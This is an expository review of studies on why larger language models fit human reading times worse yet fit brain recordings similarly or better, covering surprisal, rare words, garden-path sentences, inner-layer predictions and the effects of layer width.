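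### Straight lines and small differences

Most of these studies assume that each additional bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. If the relation is curved for large models, a straight-line regression would underestimate how well those models predict reading times. Wilcox and colleagues compared straight lines with flexible curves in eleven languages and found no significant advantage for the curves. Shain and colleagues also found a linear relation in English. Other researchers have reported that reading time rises faster or more slowly than a straight line, and one study found the faster rise especially with its strongest models, such as GPT-3. Wilcox and colleagues note that those models may predict text better than mGPT, so their test does not rule out a curve for the largest models.

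The differences in fit are also small. In the eleven-language study, surprisal from mGPT improved the log-likelihood of gaze durations by 0.012 to 0.040 per word, which makes a typical recorded time 1% to 4% more probable. The gap between models is usually even smaller. On the Chinese news reports, the log-likelihoods of total reading times under the 160-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter models differ by 112, or about 0.0006 for each of the 196,000 recorded times. A difference this small can be reliable with so many recordings, but the recordings are not independent because 98 people read the same text. Researchers also don't usually divide reading-time fit by a noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much better a model could do.

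In May 2025, the maintainers of the Natural Stories Corpus announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were shifted by one position, and they advised researchers to repeat their analyses. Both of Oh and Schuler's studies of model size appeared before the announcement, so their Natural Stories results need checking against the corrected data. The reversal does not depend on that corpus, since they also found it in the Dundee eye movements.

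### Similar surprisal from different computations

*surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) argues that if surprisal predicted reading times well even when researchers had matched those times to the wrong words, a good fit may be weaker evidence of how people process a word than researchers supposed. Early versions of surprisal theory specified what readers were predicting, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, but a large language model's probabilities come with no such account. The paper argues that choosing the best-fitting model does not explain why reading takes the time it does. It makes the same objection to choosing between words, tokens and characters by fit, since each choice implies something different about what readers predict.

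They support this with an analysis of three models of similar size: GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The analysis used the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to the activity of earlier layers to show which next word the model would predict at that point. When the models completed 3,085 sentences, the final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92, but their earlier layers looked very different. In a second test, most of GPT-2's top predictions were real words from the first layers onward, whereas Pythia's first layers produced mainly strings of symbols.

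Part of that contrast may come from the method. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read in tokens and to turn its final activity into predictions, while Pythia uses two separate tables. The final readout is therefore less suited to Pythia's early layers, and what looks like nonsense there could be useful information in another form. Still, the argument is consistent with Braun and colleagues' proof that simple networks can produce the same outputs from different internal representations.

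The same argument applies when a larger model fits reading times worse. Its final probabilities have moved away from readers' expectations, but its internal processing may not have become less human-like. *The Depth of a Prediction* describes a 2025 study that calculated surprisal from every layer of 30 models and found that intermediate layers fitted self-paced reading times and gaze durations better than the final layer. The study probably overstates this advantage because it picked the best layer for each dataset and scored it on the same data. Still, a model whose final predictions are too accurate to match a reader's may form more human-like predictions in its intermediate layers.

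## Why larger language models misjudge human reading difficulty

Larger language models give most words a higher probability than smaller ones do, so their surprisals are lower. This worsens their fit to reading times only if surprisal falls much more for some words than for others and human reading times do not show the same pattern. If every word's surprisal fell by half, the regression would double the milliseconds it assigns to each bit and make the same predictions as before. To explain the reversal, researchers have to find the words whose surprisal falls most and work out why large models predict them so much better than readers do.

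### Names and other rare words

Oh and Schuler sorted the words in their two corpora by part of speech, by whether they belonged to a name, and by their place in the structure of the sentence. They looked for the groups in which the regression's errors grew fastest as models got larger. Names were among the top two groups for every model family on both corpora. For names, other nouns and adjectives, the regression predicted reading times that were too short, and the gap grew with model size. Average surprisal on these words was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest model of a family than in the smallest.

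For some function words, such as "might" and "could", the regressions for larger models instead predicted too much reading time, even though surprisal on these words differed by less than 1 bit between the smallest and largest models. This happens because a regression assumes the same slowdown per bit for every word. Suppose a rare name has a probability of 1/1,024 under a small model and 1/8 under a large one, so its surprisal drops from 10 bits to 3, while "might" has 3 bits under both. If readers slow down by 3 milliseconds per bit of the small model's surprisal, they slow down by 30 milliseconds on the name and 9 on "might". A regression on the large model's surprisal has to predict the same slowdown for both words, because both have 3 bits. The best fit is the average, 19.5 milliseconds, which is too little for the name and too much for "might".

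Names may also be a special case. "Presley" is easy to predict after "Elvis", and larger models predict such continuations especially well. But Oh and Schuler cite experiments in which people spent longer on a name than on a common noun such as "singer", because the name brought associations to mind. If that explanation is right, part of the time readers spend on a name doesn't depend on how predictable it is, and no model's surprisal would capture it.

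*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) extends the finding to rare words in general. Across four model families and four corpora, larger models did worst relative to smaller ones on the least frequent words, which they predicted too accurately. Models of every size learned to predict rare words late in training, and the larger ones then predicted them better. Overly accurate prediction of rare words could therefore explain why fit declines both with more parameters and after about two billion tokens of training.

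Oh and Schuler also cite evidence that larger GPT-Neo models reproduce more passages of their training data word for word. But the reversal persists even when the training data doesn't include the test texts, so wide knowledge of names and rare words is a likelier cause than memorisation of those texts.

### Exact memory for earlier text

A transformer can use every earlier word in its context window exactly as written, whereas people soon forget most of the wording of what they read. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, studied rereading using the eye movements of 360 people. Each person read ten newspaper articles, then reread the one they had just finished and one from earlier in the session.

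They calculated surprisal for the second reading in two ways. In the first, they gave the model only the preceding words of the current paragraph, as if the text were new. These surprisals still predicted reading times, though less well than on a first reading, so words that are hard to predict still slow people down when they reread a text. In the second, they also gave the model the paragraph from the first reading, to match what the person had read. Surprisal then fell to nearly zero and no longer predicted reading times.

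Gruteke Klein and colleagues relate this to a finding by Vaidya and colleagues (2023) that models predict repeated text far more accurately than people do. Vaidya and colleagues traced much of the difference to induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "lamb" followed "the" earlier in the text, induction heads make "lamb" more probable after the next "the". Once the whole text is in the model's context, this copying is enough to predict nearly every word when the text is repeated.

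Small models also have this exact memory for context. Gruteke Klein and colleagues took their main results from the small Pythia-70m, which fitted reading times best of the 30 models they tried. Exact memory therefore helps explain why language models in general differ from readers. It would explain the effect of size only if larger models use distant context more in ordinary text, where exact repetition is rarer.

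Several groups have tried to reduce the mismatch by limiting the information a model can use. According to Oh and Schuler, limiting a model's context to a few words reduced how much it underestimated reading times in English and Japanese. Michaelov and Levy list further successes, including a 2025 study by Clark, Oh and Schuler that trained transformers with a recency bias, which gives words less weight the further back they are. Reducing a model's memory capacity also improved its fit.

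Some researchers, including Oh and Linzen (2025), propose making language models less superhuman by giving them limits similar to those of human readers, as Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) note in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* On this view, surprisal theory may be right even though the models fit reading times badly, because readers work under much tighter limits than the models do. If a limited model could predict reading times in difficult sentences as well as easy ones, that would support both the theory and the idea that people have limits of that kind.

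### Word pairs and triples

Michaelov and Levy offer a simpler explanation. They propose that reading times in ordinary text mostly follow the statistics of very short word sequences. A bigram probability is the probability of a word given the word before it, and a trigram probability is its probability given the two words before it. Michaelov and Levy estimated such probabilities from six text collections, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, and compared them with the same eye-movement data they used to test the Pythia models.

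Word frequency and bigram surprisal correlated best with most measures of reading time, and the correlation fell with each additional word of context. Estimating the probabilities from more text did not lower the correlation for single words and pairs, and may have raised it slightly, but it tended to lower the correlation for longer sequences. If more text were harmful in itself, it should have lowered the correlation for short sequences too.

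Michaelov and Levy then followed neural models through training. A model's predictions first resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then trigram probabilities, and later depend on wider context. The predictions nearly always fit reading times best when they were closest to those of a short-sequence model. Across copies saved during training from three model families, and across two corpora, the closer a model's surprisal was to bigram surprisal, the better it correlated with gaze duration. The correlation between closeness to bigram surprisal and fit to gaze duration was between 0.967 and 0.993.

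Michaelov and Levy argue that readers often have time to form only a rough expectation based on the last word or two. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need at least 110 milliseconds to prepare their next jump. Michaelov and Levy therefore estimate that readers start preparing to leave a word no more than about 450 milliseconds after their eyes landed on the previous one. The brain response linked to retrieving the previous word's meaning runs from about 300 to 500 milliseconds, and responses linked to fitting it into the sentence come later still. So the eyes may often move on before the reader has combined the previous word with the rest of the sentence.

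The very high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise and fall together during training will correlate closely, whatever the reason. Michaelov and Levy also correlated surprisal directly with reading time, whereas most studies first account for word length and frequency. Common words are short and quick to recognise, so a model whose surprisal followed frequency would correlate well with reading time even if readers predicted nothing. At their best, the neural models correlated slightly better with reading times than the raw counts did. Readers may respond to something beyond these statistics, such as words with related meanings, or the neural models may estimate the statistics better.

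The explanation also overlaps with the one based on rare words, and the two may describe the same change in the model. When a model learns to predict a rare word from a wide context, its surprisal for that word moves away from the value expected from the word's frequency and the previous word.

### Garden-path sentences

Most people who read "The horse raced past the barn fell" take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". The sentence means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". Sentences like this are called garden-path sentences because they lead the reader towards the wrong interpretation.

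Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much temporary ambiguity slows readers in a self-paced reading experiment with 2,000 people. They compared sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" with versions that add "who was" before "fed" to remove the ambiguity. Readers of the ambiguous version spent over 300 milliseconds longer on "remained" and the next two words. GPT-2's surprisal for the same words was only about 4 bits higher. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the approximate rate in ordinary sentences, that predicts that readers would slow by 8 milliseconds. Predicting 300 milliseconds at that rate would require 150 extra bits over the three words, which means each word would have to be about a quadrillion times less probable.

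Model size cannot be the main cause, because small models also misjudge reading difficulty. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) compared three sizes of GPT-2 in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. The smallest came closest to matching how much people slow down on garden-path sentences, but it still predicted no more than a fifth of the slowdown.

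Timkey and colleagues tested whether models fail because they keep more analyses of a sentence open than people do. A word's probability is an average over the possible analyses, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose "remained" has a probability of 1/1,000 under the tempting analysis and 1/10 under the correct one, and the correct analysis has a weight of 5%. Then

probability = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

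which is a surprisal of about 7.4 bits. If the model has already dropped the correct analysis, the probability is just 0.001, and the surprisal is about 10 bits. A model that keeps fewer analyses should therefore predict a larger garden-path effect. In this invented case, though, the difference is worth only about 5 milliseconds.

GPT-2 does not represent its analyses explicitly, so Timkey and colleagues trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars, which build a sentence's structure as they predict its words. This let them set the number of analyses the models kept, from 1 to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were largest when the models kept roughly two to ten analyses. They were smallest when the models kept only one, because that analysis was often poor even for the unambiguous sentence. But every setting predicted far less slowing than people showed.

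The effect remained far too small even when the researchers removed every correct analysis by hand, so the number of analyses can't be the main problem. The models gave "remained" too high a probability even under the wrong analysis, where the word is ungrammatical. The experiment also counts against repairs based on a single limit, because keeping fewer analyses made the garden-path effects more human-like, but keeping more improved the fit to ordinary sentences.

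Timkey and colleagues suggest that readers need a separate process, called reanalysis, to rebuild the sentence when their first analysis fails. An earlier eye-tracking study by Timkey and others supports this. Surprisal could account for the slowing when readers did not look back from the critical word to earlier text, but it greatly underestimated how often they looked back.

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether surprisal could explain the slowing if the model's probabilities were different. They fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisals would predict human reading times for garden-path sentences. A penalty kept the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal close to its original value. Without this penalty, fine-tuning could have improved the fit by lowering surprisal elsewhere, which would have raised that number. They tested each fine-tuned model on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and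 critical words were not in its fine-tuning data. The table shows how much of the human slowing the smallest GPT-2 predicted, measured at the word after "remained".

| Sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 15% | 73% |

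A model fine-tuned on only the first type of sentence also improved on the other two. The fine-tuned models fitted reading times better on three corpora of ordinary text, although they became worse at predicting the text itself. The smallest model's perplexity on the Natural Stories texts rose from 53 to 80. This fits the view that standard models predict text too well to match readers.

Fine-tuning could not produce every kind of difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that they have to recall "the reporter" from further back. Standard models wrongly predict that people will read the verb faster in the first phrase. After fine-tuning, the best model captured only 22% of the human difference, and fit to ordinary text got worse in most cases.

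Yoshida and colleagues have shown that standard models' failure on garden-path sentences does not refute surprisal theory. But because they trained their model on the slowing it was meant to explain, their result does not establish that prediction causes the slowing. They warn that researchers who can train a model in any way they like may always be able to find probabilities that fit, which would make the theory impossible to test. One remedy they suggest is to restrict training to the kind and amount of language a person encounters.

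### Predictions from inner layers

The explanations so far mostly use surprisal from a model's final output, but Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) that surprisal from intermediate layers often fits reading times better. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with up to 66 billion parameters. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models, for each fifth of a model's depth.

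| Human measure and corpus | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze duration, Dundee | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Gaze duration, UCL | 22.6 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

The Maze task shows the opposite pattern to the other three rows. Readers must choose which of two words continues the sentence before going on, which takes longer and makes them use the context more.

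When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its final one, larger models generally fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better. Larger models still fitted worse for Maze times on Natural Stories and, in a separate test with multilingual models, in several languages.

This comparison favours large models because the largest has 64 layers to choose from and the smallest only 6. With more layers, the best score is likely to be higher by chance alone. Kuribayashi and colleagues ease this concern somewhat by showing that good layers were common. In models with more than about a billion parameters, around 80% of the inner layers typically beat the best score of any final layer in the same family, although in several Pythia models fewer than half did.

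Because the logit lens can distort early layers, the researchers repeated the analysis with the tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer, learned from ordinary text without human data. The results were broadly similar.

Early layers seem to fit reading times because they make little use of context. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembled bigram surprisal, and that this resemblance fell steadily with depth (correlation −0.92). Replacing the final layer with the best inner layer also reduced errors most on longer and rarer words. These findings support the explanations based on rare words and short sequences. They also weaken the claim in the paper's title, because a layer can match gaze durations by resembling a simple table of word pairs, which few people would call human-like.

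No single layer matches human readers in every situation. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a follow-up by Kuribayashi and colleagues in which early layers again fitted ordinary reading better, but deeper layers better fitted the difficulty of syntactically challenging sentences. *The Depth of a Prediction* reports that, in the same follow-up, measuring how much a model's probabilities changed between its first and last layers improved the fit to reading times for garden-path sentences.

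### When a prediction settles

*The Depth of a Prediction* examines how the surprisal of each word changes across the layers. Two words can have the same final surprisal even though the model settled on one early and the other late. The study measures this with resolution depth, a weighted average of where in the network the changes occur:

resolution depth = sum of (position × size of change) / sum of (size of change)

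Positions run from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. In a four-layer model, if a word's surprisal falls from 12 bits to 6 after the first layer and 4 after the second, then stays there, its resolution depth is 0.19. If another word's surprisal stays at 12 bits after the first layer, then falls to 10, 8 and finally the same 4 bits, its resolution depth is 0.69.

Across eight English corpora and ten models, people generally spent longer on words with a greater resolution depth, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words that settled early. Words that settled late were often short and common, such as "and", "in" and "to". The study suggests that predicting these words takes the wider context, not just the nearby words.

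This analysis avoids a weakness of the earlier one by choosing the best layer on one part of the data and measuring fit on another. Resolution depth still improved predictions beyond that layer's surprisal, but the gain was only about 2% of the gain from ordinary surprisal, and it varied between corpora. The gain was no longer statistically significant without the two corpora that contributed most to it. Random networks showed no gain, and shuffling the order of the layers removed the gain, so the effect probably reflects something the models learned.

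Resolution depth, the relative depth at which a model's predictions settle, does not seem to change much with model size. The typical value was 0.41 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.38 in the largest one tested, which has about twelve times as many parameters.

### Whether the mismatch lies in the output

On ordinary text, larger models seem to match human reading difficulty less well mainly because their later layers use wider context to predict rare words that readers find hard. This is the best-supported explanation because the errors are concentrated on those words, the models learn to predict them at the point in training when the fit to human reading declines, and predictions from earlier layers have smaller errors. The poorer fit of larger models is therefore poor evidence that they differ from people throughout their processing.

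Small models also show a mismatch with human reading difficulty on garden-path sentences and repeated text, so the mismatch cannot come only from what larger models add in their later layers. A good fit in the early layers also doesn't mean that a model understands a sentence as a person does, because different computations can give the same surprisal.

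## Language model size and brain activity during language comprehension

Larger language models have mostly predicted human brain activity better than small ones, but the gains are modest and stop well before the largest models. These comparisons use encoding models, which predict brain activity from the whole pattern of activity in a language model's layer, whereas reading-time studies use only each word's surprisal.

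### A few percent for each tenfold increase

The clearest rise comes from the podcast experiment by Antonello and colleagues, with about 20 hours of fMRI recordings from each of three listeners. For each of the six OPT models, the researchers took the best layer and averaged the correlation between predicted and recorded activity over the whole cortex. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised this average by about 4.4%. The best model, with 30 billion parameters, scored about 15% higher than the smallest, with 125 million. If the smallest model's average correlation were 0.100, the best model's would be 0.115. (At 4.4% per tenfold increase, the gain over that range would be only about 10%. The fitted line is probably flatter because it also covers the two largest models, which did no better than the 30-billion one.)

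Adding brain data improved scores far more than adding parameters did. When Antonello and colleagues fitted the regression for the smallest model on ten times as many stories, the model's score rose by 122%.

They think the regression also caused the plateau above 30 billion parameters. A layer of the 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 units, which gives 28,672 predictors at four time delays. A layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has 9,216 units and gives 36,864 predictors, more than the roughly 33,000 time points available for fitting. Beyond that point, extra units make the regression weights harder to estimate, so a larger model predicts brain activity better only if its improvements outweigh this difficulty. If they are right, more scanning would move the plateau to larger models.

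One of their own results fits this explanation poorly. With only an hour of recordings, or about 1,800 time points, even the smallest model has more predictors than time points, yet larger models still tended to do better. The average over the whole cortex may also flatten because some regions have little room for improvement. The 30-billion model came close to the noise ceiling in the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain, and in parts of the temporal and prefrontal cortex. But it was still well below the ceiling in the angular gyrus, which many researchers associate with meaning, so the average can flatten even when predictions could still improve considerably in some regions.

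### Gains that level off

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, also found that the match between model and brain activity improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters and tended to level off among the largest models. They compared MEG recordings of three people, who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, with eight Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They predicted the models' activity from the brain's, the reverse of the usual regression. They first reduced each layer to the 50 dimensions along which its activity varied most, so that the regression had the same number of targets for models of every size.

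MEG also shows when brain activity matches a model. For nine layers of each model, Raugel and colleagues found the time after the start of a word at which brain activity best predicted that layer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, deeper layers matched later brain activity, with a correlation of 0.96 between depth and time. In the 14-million-parameter model, the correlation was 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Untrained models did not show this order. Context mattered as much as size. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.19 when it was given each word alone and 0.93 when it was given 1,000 words of context.

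Raugel and colleagues conclude that models and brains share a computational path. The timing supports the weaker claim that both go through the stages in a similar order, as would any system that identifies words before combining them into larger meanings, whatever operations it used. Each correlation is also based on nine layers and on recordings averaged over three people. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) reports a similar tendency in eye movements, with early layers of the multilingual model mGPT corresponding to early measures of reading and later layers to later ones.

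Neural fit levelled off much earlier in an fMRI study by Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*. Nine people listened to stories from a radio programme, and the researchers tested base models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters from three families. They divided each score by an estimate of how well other people's brain activity predicts the same recordings. These are the differences between the Qwen2.5 models:

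| Comparison | Difference in neural fit | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion minus 1.5 billion | 0.073 | 0.004 |
| 7 billion minus 1.5 billion | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 14 billion minus 1.5 billion | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| 7 billion minus 3 billion | −0.028 | 0.06 |
| 14 billion minus 3 billion | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion minus 7 billion | 0.028 | 0.10 |

The 3-billion-parameter model did as well as the 14-billion one, and the 1.5-billion model did clearly worse than both. The other two model families followed the same pattern, and so did the Qwen2.5 models when the same nine people read the stories instead of hearing them. Size made the most difference in regions that combine meaning over longer stretches of language, including the angular gyrus.

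Above about 3 billion parameters, a model's exact size seems to matter little for neural fit. When Oota and colleagues set the smallest half of the weights in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero, its neural fit fell only from 0.924 to 0.907. Most methods of storing the weights at lower precision also preserved neural fit, even though lower precision made models worse on tests of grammar and discourse.

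Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, had many more participants but less data from each. They used fMRI recordings of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who had listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their own language. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The larger models, with 13 or 14 billion parameters, did not predict brain activity systematically better than the smaller ones, with about 7 billion. The study used only each model's final layer, which is usually not the best layer for predicting brain activity.

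These results conflict with the slow rise in the podcast experiment less than they seem to. At 4.4% per tenfold increase, doubling a model's size should improve neural fit by only 1.3%, and going from 3 to 14 billion parameters should improve it by about 3%. With nine participants, Oota and colleagues could barely detect a difference that small. Their 3-billion-parameter model had also reached 92% of the level set by other people's brains, which left little room to improve. And they had only 3,737 time points for fitting, about a ninth as many as Antonello and colleagues. The improvement of about 8% from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters is harder to explain, since a doubling should give only 1.3%.

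### More units mean more predictors

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that larger and better-performing models tend to fit brain activity more closely. They treat this as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow and improve. If brains represent the same world, larger models should converge towards them too, but the closer fit could also have a more mundane cause.

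Larger models usually have wider layers, so a study that varies model size also varies the number of predictors in the regression. Each extra predictor makes it more likely that at least one will correlate with the brain signal, whether or not the model learned it from text.

Even an untrained network can supply useful predictors of brain activity. Its weights are random, but it still turns each word into hundreds or thousands of numbers that arbitrarily mix information about the input, such as the word's identity and position in the text. A regression can combine the numbers that happen to track the brain's response, and 5,000 numbers provide more candidates than 500. Engineers use this effect in reservoir computing, where they train only a simple readout from a large random network.

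In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested how much of the benefit of size comes from width, the number of units in each layer. They first used the final layer of 25 trained models, the largest with 66 billion parameters, to predict three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI recordings. Larger models did significantly better on three of the five datasets. They then compared each trained Pythia model, with widths from 512 to 5,120 units, with an untrained version of the same width. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained models also did better than smaller ones at every depth tested.

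To isolate the effect of training, Lin and colleagues subtracted each model's score before training from its score after training. Suppose a small model scores 0.12 after training and 0.06 before, while a large one scores 0.14 after and 0.11 before. The large model predicts the human data better, but training added 0.03 to its score, compared with 0.06 for the small one. In 14 of their 20 tests, one for each combination of five datasets and four depths, training added significantly less to larger models. On both fMRI datasets and one eye-movement dataset, training added nothing once models exceeded a few billion parameters.

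A noise ceiling could produce the same pattern if large models' scores had already reached it. But in the two datasets for which Lin and colleagues had noise ceilings, nearly all the scores were well below them. The decline also remained when they replaced ordinary regression with ridge regression.

The experiment shows that width accounts for much of the benefit of size on these datasets, though the trained models' scores still generally rose with size. Subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's assumes that both predict the same part of the signal. In visual cortex, Nakamura and colleagues found that trained and random networks can get similar scores while predicting different dimensions of the brain's response. If the same is true for language, training could contribute even when the difference in scores is zero. A more direct test would put both versions into one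 regression and measure how much the trained one adds.

Antonello and colleagues argue that width has the opposite effect in the podcast experiment, where it lowers the scores of the largest models. Both effects can be real, because extra units give a regression more features to predict from but also more weights to estimate. Which effect is larger depends on the amount of brain data and on how strongly the regression penalises large weights.

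Studies that hold the number of dimensions fixed give mixed results. Raugel and colleagues reduced every layer to 50 dimensions and still found that larger models matched brain activity better, while their untrained models matched it very poorly. According to Lin and colleagues, AlKhamissi and others selected the same number of units from every model and found that the match to brain activity did not change with model size. They chose the units by adapting a short test that neuroscientists use to locate a person's language areas.

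Cui and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that a model's correlation with brain activity depends on what its units compute as well as on how many there are. They set about 1% of each model's parameters to zero, choosing those that mattered most in all three languages. The layers kept their width, but the correlation fell by 60%. The damage was extreme, though. In one 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity on a test text rose from 6.75 to more than 3 million, and the patterns of activity for different languages partly merged. Such a model may supply the regression with less usable information than an untrained one does.

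### Simple explanations for a high score

A 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues did much to popularise comparisons between language models and brains. It reported that GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, explained all of the explainable variance in one fMRI dataset, recorded while people read short passages. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) and found much simpler explanations for this result.

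The earlier study had split sentences at random between the fitting and test data, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Because fMRI signals change slowly, the response to one sentence resembles the response to the next, and a regression can predict responses well based only on which passage a sentence came from. Feghhi and colleagues built predictors that encoded only which sentences were neighbours in a passage, and nothing about their language. These predictors outperformed GPT-2 XL, and in the dataset's two experiments they accounted for about 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT-2 XL had explained. When the researchers held out whole passages for testing, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers nearly reversed.

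When researchers held out whole passages for testing, sentence length and the sentence's position in the passage accounted for all the brain activity that an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. The network's activity reflects sentence length because one step in each layer turns random numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so adding up the activity for all the words in a sentence gives larger totals for longer sentences. For the trained model, length, position and static word vectors (lists of numbers that represent each word the same way in every sentence) explained most of the score. Word meaning in context and sentence structure added only a little.

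Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, also found, in other data, that untrained models predict brain activity partly because they respond similarly each time a word recurs, as the brain does. Training improved predictions in the same brain regions for every architecture they tested. A model's perplexity was a poor predictor of how well it fit brain activity.

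Antonello and colleagues held out entire stories, which avoids the problem of shuffled sentences, but they found another artefact. Some brain signals drift during about the first minute of a scan, and a model given all the preceding words in effect tracks how long the story has been running. In some brain areas, mostly those that process the sounds of speech, this inflated scores by up to 20%, more than the whole 15% gain from model size. The researchers removed the artefact by leaving out the first 100 seconds of each test story.

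Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared language models with electrode and MEG recordings and required each match to beat a set of controls, such as random features of equal width or the model's own activity shifted in time. None of the 146 comparisons passed. But only 35 of the 414 raw prediction scores were positive, so there was very little neural fit to explain. The result is therefore weak evidence about experiments such as the podcast study, where the predictions are much better.

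Most of these findings affect how to interpret a high neural fit more than they explain why fit rises with model size. If sentence length and word identity account for most of a score, a small model can reach most of that score too. This may be one reason why adding billions of parameters changes neural fit by only a few percent.

### Outgrowing the language network

Larger models gain abilities that the brain's language areas may not need. These areas, in the frontal and temporal lobes, specialise in understanding and producing language, and people also use other parts of the brain for reasoning and knowledge of the world. Researchers therefore distinguish formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to reason, draw on knowledge and achieve goals.

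In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural fit follows formal or functional competence more closely. According to their poster, *The LLM Language Network*, they examined models of eight sizes at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens and compared them with five sets of brain recordings. Neural fit followed formal competence more closely. Lin and colleagues report that it improved early in training and then levelled off or declined, and they saw a similar early levelling in their own data. The models "outgrow" the language network in that they keep learning to reason without getting better at predicting its activity. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the models still had room to improve on all the benchmarks.

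*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a related change within a single model during training. In most people, the left half of the brain does more of the language processing, and language models predict activity there better than on the right. This difference in prediction appeared between about 5 and 13 billion training tokens, as the model began to write well-formed prose. The model's scores on school mathematics, science questions and commonsense reasoning did not change then.

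If neural fit depends mainly on command of the language, additional parameters or text should improve it little once a model has that command. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Hosseini and others in which models trained on only 100 million words had nearly the best neural fit, although their predictions of text continued to improve with more data. The improvement in neural fit between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters is harder to explain this way, because Oota and colleagues found that their smallest models still did well on tests of grammar and meaning but predicted brain activity clearly worse than the larger ones.

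### One number or thousands

Neural fit rises or levels off with model size, whereas reading-time fit often falls. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) makes it unlikely that this difference arises because larger models suit brain recordings better than eye movements. Lin and Schuler used surprisals from 17 models to predict fMRI recordings from the language areas of 78 people listening to stories. The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, in which Oh and Schuler had found the decline for reading times. Larger models again did worse. They also did worse on the recordings of people reading short passages, although that trend was weaker and lost statistical significance in a second analysis that averaged over readers.

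The vector experiments by Lin and colleagues fill in the other half of the comparison, because they used whole layers to predict both kinds of data:

| What the regression receives from the model | Reading times | fMRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprisal | Fit usually falls with size | Fit falls with size |
| All units in the final layer | Fit rises on two datasets, no clear trend on the third | Fit rises on one dataset, no clear trend on the other |

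Whether larger models match human data better or worse depends much more on what researchers take from the model, surprisal or the activations of a whole layer, than on whether they compare it with eye movements or brain activity. Apart from the weights for baseline properties of the word, a regression on surprisal fits one weight, while a regression on a whole layer fits one for every unit.

As a model learns more facts that readers may not know, its surprisal moves away from readers' expectations, but its layers may still contain information that fits human data. For example, when a travel article about Madagascar mentions Antananarivo, the capital, readers who don't know the city slow down. A large model may represent both that the word is rare and that the article makes it likely. When researchers fit weights to a whole layer, the regression can use the information about rarity and give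 the rest a weight near zero. Surprisal combines both facts into one low number, so no weight can separate them.

Results from individual layers support this account. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) measured surprisal and neural fit across the layers of a model, using brain recordings from Chinese, English and French speakers. Surprisal fell gradually and then dropped sharply at the last layer, so that layer predicted the next word best, but the middle layers predicted brain activity best.

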